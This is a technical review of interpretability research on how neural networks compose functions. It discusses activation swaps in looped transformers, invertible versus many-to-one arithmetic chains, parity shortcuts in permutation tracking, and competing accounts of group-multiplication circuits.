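| Position of the swap | Where they looked for the effect | Predicted entity came first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | position 6 | 58 of 64 (90.6%) |
| 5 | position 14 | 46 of 64 (71.9%) |
| 5 | final answer | 47 of 64 (73.4%) |
| 12 | position 13 | 36 of 64 (56.25%) |

After the swap at position 5, the network gave the original answer in only 8 of 64 cases. It answered 85.9% of the prompts correctly without a swap, so 73.4% is closer to the achievable maximum than it looks. The swap at position 12, which tests a step the network never had to perform in training, was less successful, although the average probability of the original entity at position 13 fell from 0.745 to 0.038.

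Part of that fall is damage from the swap. Liang and colleagues also tried donors that began differently but reached the same entity at position 12. If the site carried only the entity, the original entity at position 13 should have kept the probability it had without a swap, 0.745. Its probability was 0.344, much higher than 0.038 but less than half of 0.745. This is consistent with the activation carrying both the entity and other information that the next step depends on. Massoli and colleagues replaced a smaller part of the activation and got a near-perfect result, but they used a different network, so the smaller replacement may not explain all of the difference.

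With the same-relation donors, we also can't tell whether the site carries the entity at position 5 or an earlier one on the donor's path. If the site carried the fourth entity, the recipient's fifth relation would still map that entity to the donor's fifth entity.

A more informative experiment moved the activation for the second entity on a path to position 12 of the same path, where a different relation comes next. DR-Loop gave an average probability of 0.336 to the entity reached by applying the relation at position 13 to the moved entity, and 0.037 to the entity that had originally followed it. DR-Loop therefore applied the local relation to the moved entity at least some of the time.

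Two other networks, trained on graphs with 8 and 12 relations, gave the predicted final answer after 51.6% and 50.0% of swaps at position 5. For MR-Loop, a second knowledge-graph network did about as well as the first. On their arithmetic and lookup-table tasks, Liang and colleagues used activations from an earlier or later pass of the same run, rather than donor activations from a different prompt. This lowered accuracy to 6.2% and 0% in the reported tests. The drop shows that the networks depend on the end marker, but not that they would continue correctly from another prompt's value.

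### Values that the network can no longer use

Swaps can also fail when the right value is present. In DR-Loop, Liang and colleagues compared a fresh activation, taken when the correct entity first reached an average lens probability of 0.5, with an aged one taken from the same position five passes later. The aged activation for the second entity still decoded correctly in 96.9% of cases.

They then transplanted each activation into position 5 and measured the average probability of the predicted next entity, at the pass where it was highest. The fresh activation scored 0.650 and the aged one 0.038. (These probabilities are not comparable with the percentages of correct answers above.) The lens could still read the entity in the aged activation, but the network could hardly use it for the next step.

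A single vector accounted for most of the difference in score between fresh and aged activations. Liang and colleagues averaged the differences between the two sets of activations, scaled the result, and added it to the aged ones, which raised the score to 0.698. Subtracting the vector from the fresh activations lowered their score to 0.031. The vector also worked at positions beyond the training length, though less well at the latest ones.

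The swap also depends on earlier processing at the receiving position. Resetting the next position to its state before any processing lowered the fresh donor's score from 0.650 to 0.057, even though the lens still identified the relation there with almost complete certainty.

In MR-Loop, a similar problem affects long prompts. Liang and colleagues paired each prompt of 29 relations with a shorter one containing only the first 19, so the correct entities were the same up to that point. Copying the end marker's activation from the short run into the long one raised accuracy on the next entity from 5.5% to 83.6%, averaged over relations 12 to 19, nearly matching the short runs' 84.0%. The swap changed the output a great deal even though both runs had the same correct intermediate results, because the long run's activation had deteriorated.

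Even when the remaining map is injective, a swap can fail for several reasons. The site may not hold the value, a later position may already have read it, or the activation may come from the wrong stage of the computation. In a looped network, it is worth repeating a failed swap on earlier passes before concluding that the network doesn't use the site.

### What a successful swap leaves open

When the activation is swapped at a position after all the operators, the donor's activation may already contain the donor's answer. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers to follow a cycle of 16 nodes for a given number of steps. The prompt lists the cycle's edges in random order, and the network answers at the end, where it has access to the whole prompt. Because each step is a permutation, replacing an intermediate node with a different one always changes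 the correct answer.

The first donor runs used the same cycle but a different starting node. Two of the three networks always gave the donor's answer when the swap came after the second pass, and the third did so when it came after the sixth pass or later. A network would give the donor's answer if it continued from the donor's current node, but also if it had copied the donor's starting node or had already found the answer.

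A donor with a different cycle distinguishes these cases, because the correct prediction then starts on the donor's cycle and finishes on the recipient's. Only one of five networks gave the predicted node, and in a second design with more passes, none did. The other networks may store the current node in a form tied to its own cycle, or the swap may have disrupted them. Either way, the perfect score with the first kind of donor was weaker evidence than it seemed. In DR-Loop, the order of the prompt partly guards against this problem, because position 5 can't access the relations after it and so can't hold the final answer.

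Such tests are based on causal abstraction, a general theory for comparing a network with a simple algorithm, in which a swap is called an interchange intervention. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes the intervention as computing the output for one input while setting chosen variables to the values they would have had for another. The researcher does this in both the algorithm and the network and compares the outputs. *PLOT* (2026) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the share of input pairs on which the two outputs agree. In a composition task, the algorithm is the pair of function tables, and its intermediate variable is f(x).

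A network may spread a value over many entries of an activation, so *Causal Abstraction* (2023) also covers swaps in a new set of coordinates. The researcher transforms the activations with an invertible function, swaps some of the new coordinates between runs, and then applies the inverse. This function acts only on activations, and it must be invertible even when the task's own functions are many-to-one.

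An overly complex translation can undermine the test. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complex. They also reached 100% interchange accuracy on a language task with randomly initialized language models, which can't do the task. In a composition network, a complex translation could contain the table for f, just as an overly flexible probe can. Swapping whole activations avoids this problem because there is no translation to train. A researcher who trains a translation should also train one on an untrained network, to see how much of the score comes from the translation alone.

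Even perfect accuracy with a restricted method may not identify a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested two candidate algorithms on every group of units and found 159 placements with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Larger networks of the same kind had more such placements, and fewer than 2% of all the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates.

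These networks are far smaller than a transformer, and XOR has only two possible answers for a swap to distinguish. A bijection on eight tokens makes each prediction more specific, but similar ambiguities remain. For example, a swap can't detect relabelling. If the network stores 4 whenever the intermediate result is 3, the swap moves the 4, and the layers that apply g treat it as a 3 and output g(3), which is 1. Swaps are therefore useful where the logit lens fails, provided both runs encode intermediate results the same way.

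A more serious ambiguity arises if every training prompt ends in G. The network could then compute g(f(x)) at the position of F, and every swap there would still give the predicted answer. Varying the last operator in training and testing rules this out. If the donor's intermediate result is 3, the answer after the swap should be 1 when the recipient ends in G, 4 when it ends in R and 7 when it ends in F.

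Explanations can also differ in how finely they divide the computation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an interpretation depends on the chosen level of abstraction, so a network can have several. On "4 F R G", swapping in a 3 at the position of F should change the answer from 7 to 0 whether the network applies r and then g or has memorized the combined table for R G. Testing for the value between r and g requires a second swap, at the position of R.

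## Experiments that compare invertible and many-to-one functions

Invertible functions make swaps easier to interpret, but they may also change what a network learns. Two papers from 2026 test this by training networks on both invertible and many-to-one functions. Liang and Pan used a network that reasons in continuous vectors before it answers, and Liang and colleagues used the looped transformers MR-Loop and DR-Loop. Their results seem to conflict, because on long chains of bijections the continuous-vector network shows no intermediate results, while successful MR-Loop networks show nearly all of them.

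### How much a multiplication merges

In the arithmetic task, each step turns the running value s into sx + b modulo m, where x is the next number in the prompt. Adding b only shifts the values, so the multiplication decides whether anything merges. Two values s and s′ have the same product exactly when m divides (s − s′)x. If d is the greatest common divisor of x and m, this happens exactly when m/d divides s − s′. Each output therefore comes from d different inputs, and

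$$\text{number of different outputs} = \frac{m}{d}, \qquad d = \gcd(x,m)$$

The step x → ax + b (mod m) is a bijection when d = gcd(a, m) is 1, and d-to-one otherwise. For m = 50 and b = 1, the multiplier a = 10 produces only five values (1, 11, 21, 31 and 41), each from ten inputs, while a = 3 gives each of the 50 inputs a different output.

Of the 49 nonzero multipliers modulo 50, 20 are invertible. If the multipliers are random, the probability that the last k steps are all invertible is (20/49)^k. In a long chain, the average length of this closing run of invertible steps is

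$$\sum_{k\ge 1}\left(\frac{20}{49}\right)^k = \frac{20}{29} \approx 0.69$$

A many-to-one step is usually the last or second-last in the chain. With a prime modulus, distinct values never merge. Liang and Pan conclude that for composite moduli, the answer depends mostly on the last few multipliers and a coarse summary of the earlier steps.

The closing run alone doesn't show how coarse that summary is. Of the 29 many-to-one multipliers modulo 50, 20 share only the factor 2 with the modulus. Such a step loses one bit out of about 5.6, and a second one loses nothing more. The product of all the remaining multipliers gives the full picture. Applying x and then y gives

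$$(sx+1)y+1 = s\,xy + y + 1$$

If the product of the remaining multipliers is a multiple of 50, the answer does not depend on s. For example, if the remaining multipliers are 10 and 5, the answer is 50s + 6, which is 6 modulo 50 for every s. A network can give that answer without computing s.

With random nonzero multipliers, the intermediate result s has no effect on the answer in 26% of cases when five steps remain, 60% when ten remain and 98% when thirty remain, as they do after the first step of a 31-step chain. These percentages are original calculations.

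### A network that reasons in continuous vectors

Liang and Pan's experiments use a network called CODI (Continuous Chain-of-Thought via Self-Distillation). Before answering, it produces a fixed number of vectors, six by default, in place of written steps. It also learns a second mode in which it writes the steps out. The main version has three layers and uses modulus 50.

On two-step prompts, the logit lens gave the intermediate result an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71 at the six vectors. To test whether the answer depended on the intermediate result, Liang and Pan stopped the answer position from reading the vectors and the markers on either side of them. Accuracy fell to 3.8% on prompts the network had previously answered correctly. It was 97% when they left only the second vector readable and 28% when they left only the sixth.

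Another experiment swapped in activations from donor prompts, which had the same last multiplier but a different intermediate result. The network gave the donor prompt's answer in 90.1% of cases for swaps at the marker before the vectors, 71.5% at the second vector and 0.5% at the fifth. The intermediate result could still be decoded with the lens at the later vectors, even though swaps there had almost no effect. The last multiplier reached the answer position without passing through the vectors.

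With three steps, both intermediate results usually appeared in order, although some runs showed only the later one. From four steps onwards, even at 31, the lens and the probes reliably found only the last intermediate result, or sometimes the last two. Varying the number of vectors from 1 to 20, or the number of layers from 2 to 7, didn't make the earlier results reappear.

Merging is a good explanation for the missing early results at 31 steps, but a weaker one at four. When three steps remain, two different values modulo 50 lead to the same answer only about 18% of the time. To answer four-step prompts correctly, a network therefore still needs most of the information in its first intermediate result. The network may store that information in a form the lens and probes can't read, or it may answer many of these prompts incorrectly.

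### Prime moduli

Liang and Pan then trained networks with every modulus from 41 to 50. The table shows accuracy over prompts containing 1 to 32 numbers for CODI and two ordinary transformers, one that answers directly and one that writes out the steps. The column on lost values is this report's own calculation of the probability that ten random remaining multipliers have a product divisible by the modulus, in which case the earlier value has no effect on the answer.

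| Modulus | Average closing run | Earlier value lost after ten steps | CODI | Direct answer | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.5 | 92% | 91.1% | 45.6% | 100% |
| 45 | 1.2 | 78% | 67.1% | 39.9% | 100% |
| 42 | 0.4 | 71% | 66.4% | 35.7% | 100% |
| 50 | 0.7 | 60% | 44.0% | 25.8% | 100% |
| 44 | 0.9 | 51% | 34.2% | 18.4% | 97.3% |
| 49 | 7.0 | 36% | 20.0% | 8.5% | 100% |
| 46 | 1.0 | 20% | 16.7% | 5.9% | 93.6% |
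| 41 (prime) | whole chain | 0% | 8.7% | 5.4% | 100% |
| 43 (prime) | whole chain | 0% | 8.6% | 5.3% | 28.7% |
| 47 (prime) | whole chain | 0% | 8.3% | 2.1% | 90.9% |

CODI does worst on the three primes, but its accuracy on 46 and 49 isn't much higher, so whether a modulus is prime doesn't fully explain the differences. The length of the closing run doesn't explain them either, since it is shorter for 46 than for 45, yet CODI's accuracy is four times higher for 45. Ranking the seven composite moduli by the probability of losing the earlier value gives exactly the same order as ranking them by CODI's accuracy, and the direct-answer network's accuracy follows that order too. For 46 = 2 × 23, only the multiplier 23 contributes the factor 23, so most chains lose just one bit.

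This supports Liang and Pan's view that merging makes the task easier for CODI. The order is the same for twenty remaining steps, and for five steps, only 42 and 45 swap. But this is a post hoc comparison of ten published accuracies, and small prime factors could help in other ways.

At modulus 41, the late intermediate result also disappears from the lens. CODI had probably not learned to compose steps at all, which would explain this more simply than invertibility. If all lengths count equally, a network that solved the prompts with one or two numbers, which need at most one multiplication, and guessed on the other 30 lengths would score about 8.5% at modulus 41, 8.4% at 43 and 8.2% at 47. CODI's scores are almost the same. The lens results are averages over all test prompts, including those CODI answered incorrectly. The missing trace is therefore weak evidence of how a network that can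 solve long bijective chains would represent their intermediate results.

A three-layer transformer can solve such chains if it writes out the steps, as its 100% accuracy at modulus 41 shows. Its much lower score at 43 can't be due to 43 being prime, because the model did well at the other two prime moduli.

### Setting the share of bijections directly

Changing the modulus changes the arithmetic as well as the amount of merging. Liang and Pan therefore also trained CODI on arbitrary lookup tables, with eight functions on 50 tokens. They chose how many of the eight were random permutations, and gave each of the others between 1 and 49 different outputs. Their results with the logit lens were as follows:

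| Steps in the chain | No bijections | Some bijections | Only bijections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | all intermediate results | all intermediate results | all intermediate results |
| 5 | all intermediate results | only late ones | no reliable trace |
| 7 and 9 | only the last | only the last | no reliable trace |

On short chains, CODI showed every intermediate result even when all functions were bijections. Patching on two- and three-step prompts confirmed that CODI used these results. So invertibility doesn't prevent it from working step by step, at least up to four steps.

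The five-step results are harder to explain by merging alone. Early intermediate results matter least when the library contains no bijections, yet that library gave the most complete trace. Merging allows a network to discard early values but doesn't force it to. Liang and Pan attribute the pattern to the difficulty of the task relative to the size of the network and the amount of training. In their view, the fully many-to-one library is easy enough for CODI to keep every intermediate result, even with five steps. On somewhat harder tasks it tends to keep only the late ones, and on the hardest it shows no trace of the intermediate results.

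Intermediate results are also easier to guess after many-to-one functions, which in Liang and Pan's libraries may have very few outputs or only one. The baseline for a trace in the many-to-one columns should therefore be the best guess possible from the operators alone.

Liang and Pan report no accuracies for the lookup tables, so the bottom right of the table is hard to interpret. If the network failed on bijective chains of seven and nine steps, the missing trace has the same simple explanation as it does at the prime moduli. If the network answered them correctly, it must have kept the necessary information in some other form, and the missing trace would be much more surprising.

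### Looped transformers on three kinds of task

Liang and colleagues trained MR-Loop and DR-Loop on chains of up to 11 steps and tested whether they could answer longer ones. For the arithmetic task, they used the moduli 11, 19, 25, 29, 30, 35, 40 and 50. Their lookup-table libraries had 8 or 16 functions on 16 or 32 tokens, and either half or all of the functions were bijections. The relations in their knowledge graphs were permutations. The table counts the configurations in which each network succeeded on longer chains:

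| Task | MR-Loop | DR-Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, prime modulus | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Arithmetic, composite modulus | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Lookup tables, half bijections | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Lookup tables, only bijections | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Knowledge graphs | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

In the arithmetic task, both networks did better with composite moduli, which let different values merge into one, than with prime moduli. MR-Loop succeeded with only one prime modulus, 11, which was the smallest, while DR-Loop failed with only one composite modulus, 50, which was the largest.

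The lookup tables are a cleaner comparison because the number of tokens and functions stays the same while the share of bijections changes. Invertibility did not affect which of these configurations succeeded. DR-Loop succeeded with all four libraries of 8 functions and failed with all four libraries of 16. On the knowledge graphs, it succeeded in exactly the three configurations where every relation was available from every entity.

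This doesn't rule out an effect of merging, since the half-bijective libraries merge values much less often than the modulus-50 functions do. If half the functions on 16 tokens are random many-to-one tables, two different values have roughly a 1 in 32 chance of merging at each step. After ten steps, about 27% of pairs have merged, compared with about 66% at modulus 50. The published results for these configurations also show only success or failure, which could hide differences in accuracy.

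Liang and colleagues then used the logit lens to see which successful networks showed the intermediate results. MR-Loop did so almost completely on three tasks without merging. On prompts of length 15, the lens was correct 93.8% to 100% of the time on a knowledge graph and 95.3% to 98.4% at modulus 11. On a bijective library of eight functions it was correct every time. (The last two figures leave out the earliest readouts, which were less reliable.)

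At modulus 50, MR-Loop also succeeded on longer chains, but the lens recovered the early intermediate results poorly and became reliable only near the end. The same happened with a half-bijective library of 16 functions on 16 tokens. DR-Loop produced correct final answers with a half-bijective library of eight functions, even though the lens could barely detect many of its intermediate results.

Merging explains the weak early trace better at modulus 50 than for the lookup tables. In a library where only about 27% of pairs merge within ten steps, an early value usually still affects the answer, so a network that answers correctly must keep most of that information in some form, even if the lens can't detect it. The library with the weak trace also had twice as many functions as the bijective one with the perfect trace, so greater difficulty may partly explain the difference. Liang and colleagues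 note that some many-to-one tasks produced nearly complete traces, and that merging alone doesn't determine what a network learns.

### Why the results don't contradict each other

The two papers appear to disagree because MR-Loop solves the task and CODI mostly doesn't. At prime moduli, CODI's accuracy is close to chance on all but the shortest prompts, while MR-Loop answers long chains correctly at modulus 11 and with bijective lookup tables. When the remaining map is bijective, a network has to keep its intermediate results distinct only if it answers correctly, so CODI's missing trace is unsurprising.

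Experiments show that MR-Loop uses the output code on these tasks. Invertibility doesn't guarantee this, because a network could relabel the values and still answer correctly.

Invertibility may also make a stepwise solution harder to find during training. If the modulus is prime, the intermediate result s is nonzero and the last multiplier is a random nonzero number, the answer is equally likely to be any value except 1, whatever s is. Computing s therefore barely improves a network's predictions until the network also learns to use the last multiplier. At modulus 50, computing s improves predictions even before then, because some values of s narrow down the answer. If s is 10, for example, the answer must be 1, 11, 21, 31 or 41.

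*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) describes a related effect in networks that learn from rewards. It uses finite automata, which move between states according to a sequence of symbols. In parity, for example, a single random later symbol makes even and odd equally likely, whatever the state was before. The paper found what it calls perception gaps in 86 of 103 automata whose symbols all permute the states (83%), and in 20 of 50 others (40%). The setting is quite different from function composition with a known answer, but the difference between the two groups is in the same direction.

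A network may solve a bijective task without learning steps it can reuse. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) trained transformers to compose sequences of permutations and concluded that they learned largely separate solutions for each sequence length. Such a network could answer four-step prompts correctly using a different computation from the one it uses on three-step prompts. Invertibility keeps distinct inputs from merging, but it doesn't ensure that training finds a procedure that applies one function at a time.

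### Other differences between the experiments

Difficulty is the most important confound. CODI's trace was already unreliable on two-step prompts at modulus 41, but it was complete up to four steps with eight bijective lookup tables. Neither task merges values, so something else must explain the difference. One possible cause is the number of facts to learn, which is 40 × 41 = 1,640 combinations of multiplier and value at modulus 41 but 8 × 50 = 400 entries in the lookup tables.

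The number of facts doesn't fully explain these results, though. MR-Loop failed at modulus 19, which has 342 combinations, but succeeded on a graph of 100 entities and 12 relations, which has 1,200. A large modulus isn't a problem in itself either. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) studies a one-layer transformer that learns the full multiplication table modulo 165, including multipliers that map different values to the same result. That network only has to multiply once, so the difficulty with long chains seems to be carrying results from one step to the next.

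Composite moduli also have an advantage that doesn't depend on merging. A number from 0 to 49 is determined by its remainders after division by 2 and by 25, and each remainder can be updated without knowing the other. A network could therefore learn the task in parts, and reduce its loss by learning only whether the answer is even or odd. A task with a prime modulus can't be split this way. Since composite moduli allow both merging and splitting, the arithmetic experiments can't separate their effects.

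The networks also differ. CODI has a fixed number of vectors, while MR-Loop makes more passes on longer prompts. Only CODI's training includes written steps. These differences could affect both accuracy and the trace.

Liang and Pan's direct-answer transformers gave very different results on the same functions depending on their architecture. On five-step prompts at modulus 50, a three-layer network showed the full sequence of intermediate results, each at the position of the next input number, while a five-layer network showed almost none. A complete trace is therefore possible even when many of the functions are many-to-one, but a modest change to the network can remove it.

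Bijective tasks may be much easier for other architectures. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) wrote permutation composition as short programs that print some of the intermediate values. Certain linear recurrent networks, which update a running state with each token, did very well on this task, while transformers failed. Poor results on long bijective chains may therefore be due more to a limitation of transformers than to the task.

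The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Jia Liang and Liangming Pan co-wrote both main comparisons, and both papers rely heavily on the logit lens. The detailed MR-Loop measurements come from one trained network per configuration. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) accepts the finding that CODI compresses its reasoning on longer chains, but argues that earlier work hasn't explained why or how this happens.

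A cleaner experiment would keep modulus 50 and change only the multipliers. One network would train on the 20 invertible multipliers and another on 20 of the 29 that merge values. The alphabet, the number of operators and the factors of the modulus would then be the same for both. The researcher would also need to train several networks of each kind and compare their traces at similar accuracy, on prompts the networks answer correctly. Otherwise, the traces could again differ because one network learned the task and the other failed.

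## Solutions that never compute the intermediate result

A network can answer "4 F G" without computing the intermediate result f(4) = 1. It can combine the two operators into the single function g∘f and then look up 4 in the combined table. Using bijections doesn't prevent this. They let us recover the intermediate result from the answer by inverting g, but that doesn't mean the network computed it.

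### Combining the operators first

These are the combined tables for three pairs of operators from the running example:

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F then G: g(f(x)) | 1 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| R then G: g(r(x)) | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| F then H: h(f(x)) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows that many-to-one functions can be combined in the same way. All that matters is that function composition is associative, which means that the grouping of the steps doesn't affect the result:

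$$g\circ(r\circ f) = (g\circ r)\circ f$$

Longer chains therefore let a network combine some operators and apply others individually. On "4 F R G", a network that applies one function at a time computes 1 and then 2 before it reaches 7. A network that first combines all three operators computes neither 1 nor 2. A network that combines only R and G computes 1, then looks it up in the second row of the table to get 7 without computing 2. If a researcher finds the 1 but not the 2, the network may still be working correctly.

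The order of the tokens in the prompt can favour one solution. In "F G 4", the only useful work the network can do before it reaches the 4 is to combine the operators, whereas in "4 F G" it can compute f(4) as soon as it reaches F.

The table needed to memorize every combination grows quickly with the number of operators in the chain. The four functions have 32 entries in total, the 16 ordered pairs have 128, and the 4,096 sequences of six operators have 32,768. A network can instead compute the combined function from its parts. How hard this is depends partly on how many different functions can result. Operators that add a constant modulo 8 always combine into another operator of the same kind, so a chain of any length gives one of eight functions. Chains of F, R and G can produce all 40,320 permutations of the eight tokens.

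### How transformers track permutations

The best evidence that transformers combine operators comes from Li and colleagues, whose probes on permutation sequences found no sign that the network applies one permutation per layer. Their task starts with a row of objects, and each token in the prompt rearranges them. After every token, the network has to output the current arrangement. In terms of function composition, the alphabet is the set of possible arrangements (6 for three objects, 120 for five), and each rearrangement is a bijection on that alphabet.

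In the associative algorithm, the network combines neighbouring permutations into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on. With eight permutations $a_0$ to $a_7$, the last position holds $a_6a_7$ after one layer and $a_4a_5a_6a_7$ after two. The third layer combines this with the product of the first four, which the position of $a_3$ has computed by then. The final answer uses only three of the seven earlier running products, those after the first, second and fourth permutations, though the network still has to output the other four at their own positions.

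To find out which method a network uses, Li and colleagues combined probes with a form of activation patching that they call prefix patching. They changed the first permutation of a sequence, which changed the final answer. Then they restored the original activations at one layer, from the first position up to a chosen one, and measured how far the original answer returned. The number of positions they need to restore shows how far the information from the first permutation has travelled. For eight permutations, the two methods predict:

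| Restored after layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One permutation per layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Pairs, then fours, then eights | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 permutations for each number of objects and kept a tenth of them for analysis. Most of their networks were versions of Pythia-160M, a small 12-layer language model. Some networks matched the associative algorithm, and the others matched a variant that first computes the parity of the result. Probing and patching gave the same classification for every network.

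Limited depth partly explains the absence of a one-at-a-time method. A 12-layer network can't apply 100 permutations at a rate of one per layer, but repeated pairing needs only seven rounds. The absence is therefore little evidence about two-step prompts, where both methods fit easily. Fast methods are also possible for arbitrary permutations, as the construction in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* shows.

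Li and colleagues caution that their patterns are necessary for each algorithm but not sufficient. A network could show the doubling pattern and still differ in detail from the corresponding algorithm.

### The parity shortcut

Every permutation can be made by a series of swaps of two objects. It is even if the number of swaps is even, and odd otherwise. Different series can produce the same permutation, but either they all have an even number of swaps or they all have an odd number.

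Swapping the first two objects in the row A B C gives B A C, and swapping the last two then gives B C A. Each swap is odd, so the combination is even. The even arrangements are A B C, B C A and C A B, and the odd ones are B A C, A C B and C B A. A network that has only counted two odd permutations in the prompt can exclude the three odd arrangements. *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (2026) notes that even permutations always make up half of the total, so for five objects parity excludes 60 of the 120 answers. The count doesn't depend on the order of the permutations, so the network can find the parity of a long sequence in a few layers.

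This shortcut depends on the functions being permutations. A series of swaps never merges two tokens, so no series of swaps produces the many-to-one function h. Nor can a researcher simply declare h to be even or odd. Let s be the function that swaps 0 and 1. Since h sends both to 0, applying s before h makes no difference:

$$h\circ s = h$$

Composing h with the odd function s gives h again. If h had a parity, composing it with s would have to change that parity, so h has none. A chain containing even one H therefore has no parity either.

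Parity also helps only if the answer gives the whole arrangement. In the running example, f, r and g each move the eight tokens in a single cycle, which takes seven swaps, so all three are odd and g∘f is even. But exactly half of the permutations that send 4 to 2 are even, as are half of those that send 4 to any other token, so the network can't use the parity of g∘f to narrow down g(f(4)). The exception is a library that generates only a small set of functions. For example, if every operator is R, an even number of steps always takes 4 to an even digit.

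In the networks that used parity, Li and colleagues could decode it with probes in early layers, well before they could decode the full arrangement. With three objects, the arrangement probe assigned about a third of the probability to the correct answer at that stage, as expected if only the three arrangements with the right parity remained possible. In the other group, a linear probe could decode parity only in the last layer or not at all.

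Prefix patching also separates the two groups, but only when the changed first permutation has the opposite parity to the original. When the parities match, both groups show the doubling pattern. When they differ, a network that uses parity has already computed the wrong parity after a few layers. Restoring part of the prefix then moves the prediction towards the original arrangement, but with the wrong parity, and only restoring the whole prefix fully recovers the answer.

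Attention patterns are consistent with this account. Li and colleagues scored each attention head (one of several parallel parts of an attention layer) by the share of sequence lengths at which it paid significantly more attention to odd permutations than to even ones. For permutations of three objects, the best head in a parity network scored 90.1%, compared with 3.3% in a network without the shortcut. For five objects, the scores were 83.6% and 5.9%.

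The order of the training data alone can determine which of the two methods a network learns. GPT-2 networks split about evenly between them, while Pythia networks tended to use the parity method only when trained from scratch. Training first on parity alone pushed both kinds of network towards the parity method, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise not have used it. Networks that used this method learned the parity of whole sequences first and the arrangements later. They also tended to do worse on sequences longer than those in training, and their answers still had the right parity at some lengths where they were no longer correct.

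All of these networks learned from the same invertible functions, so invertibility can't have determined which method they used.

### Adding up the operators

Modular addition allows an even simpler route because the order of the steps does not matter. Starting from 4 and adding 3, 6 and 5 modulo 8 gives 7, 5 and finally 2. A network can instead add up the operators first, which gives 14, or 6 modulo 8, and then add 6 to 4 to get 2 without computing the 7 or the 5.

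Addition modulo 8, whose table is a Latin square, is especially well suited to linear probes and operator swaps, but it is also one of the easiest tasks to solve without computing intermediate results, which complicates experimental design.

Swapping activations can still distinguish the two routes. Suppose the recipient starts from 4 and adds 3 and then 6, giving the values 4, 7 and 5. The donor starts from 2 and adds 5, which also gives 7. If the activation at the first operator holds the running value, replacing it with the donor's should leave the answer at 5. If it holds the number to be added, the network will compute 4 + 5 + 6, and the answer will change to 7.

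Networks can also split the sum into smaller problems. By the Chinese remainder theorem, for example, a number modulo 15 is determined by its remainders after division by 3 and 5. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that trained networks use an approximate version of this theorem that also works when the modulus doesn't divide evenly. Each neuron responds to an approximately regular subset of the numbers, and the subsets overlap at the correct answer.

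A network with a single hidden layer can't compute one product and then use it in another. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sequential Group Composition* that such a network can still learn to compose a whole sequence of group elements at once, but that the number of hidden units must grow exponentially with the sequence's length. For addition modulo 8, their formula gives 24 units for two elements, 384 for five and 22,528 for ten. They also construct deeper networks that avoid this growth by combining elements one at a time or in pairs, but they don't prove that training finds these solutions.

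### Representations or cosets

Researchers have disagreed about what networks learn even for a single multiplication of two group elements. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that they use representations, which assign a matrix to each group element so that multiplying matrices corresponds to composing elements. In addition modulo 8, for example, each number can be represented by a rotation of that many times 45 degrees. Adding 3 and 4 then means rotating by 135 degrees and by 180, and the total of 315 degrees represents 7. In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up the matrices of both inputs, multiplies them in its MLP layer and gives the highest score to the element whose matrix matches the product.

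*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) reports a different algorithm for the same task. A coset is the set of elements produced by multiplying every member of a subgroup by one fixed element. For example, the permutations of five objects that send object 1 to place 3 form a coset. In this account, each neuron checks whether the product belongs to a particular coset and, if it doesn't, raises the scores of all answers outside that coset. Together, many such checks identify the correct answer.

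Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts describe real properties of the neurons but leave out how the neurons work together. In their explanation, the network learns a small set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. For five objects, these can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, which change places just as the objects do. This explains the role of cosets, because the permutations that send a given vector to the same place form a coset.

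Parity appears here too, in a circuit of only two neurons. Let s be 1 for an even permutation and −1 for an odd one. For inputs x and y, the circuit gives a candidate answer z the score

$$s(z)\,\big(1-|s(x)-s(y)|\big)$$

If x and y have the same parity, the bracket is 1 and even answers score higher. If their parities differ, the bracket is −1 and odd answers score higher.

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by using each one to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy faster than by trying every input. They trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. Their own explanation yielded a guarantee of at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time of a full check. The coset explanation yielded no accuracy guarantee for any network. They point out that a failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the proof may rely on overly pessimistic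 assumptions.

They took the interventions that had supported the coset explanation and repeated them on a network for which that explanation can't be right. The results again seemed to support it. An intervention such as a swap can therefore appear to support an algorithm that the network doesn't use.

The dispute is now partly settled. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that training a simplified two-layer network drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation (one that can't be split into smaller ones). They also prove that the neuron's weights take an especially simple form within that representation, consistent with what Wu and colleagues found. However, the theorem doesn't require the small sets of vectors that link representations to cosets, and it assumes a quadratic activation function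 and training on every pair of elements.

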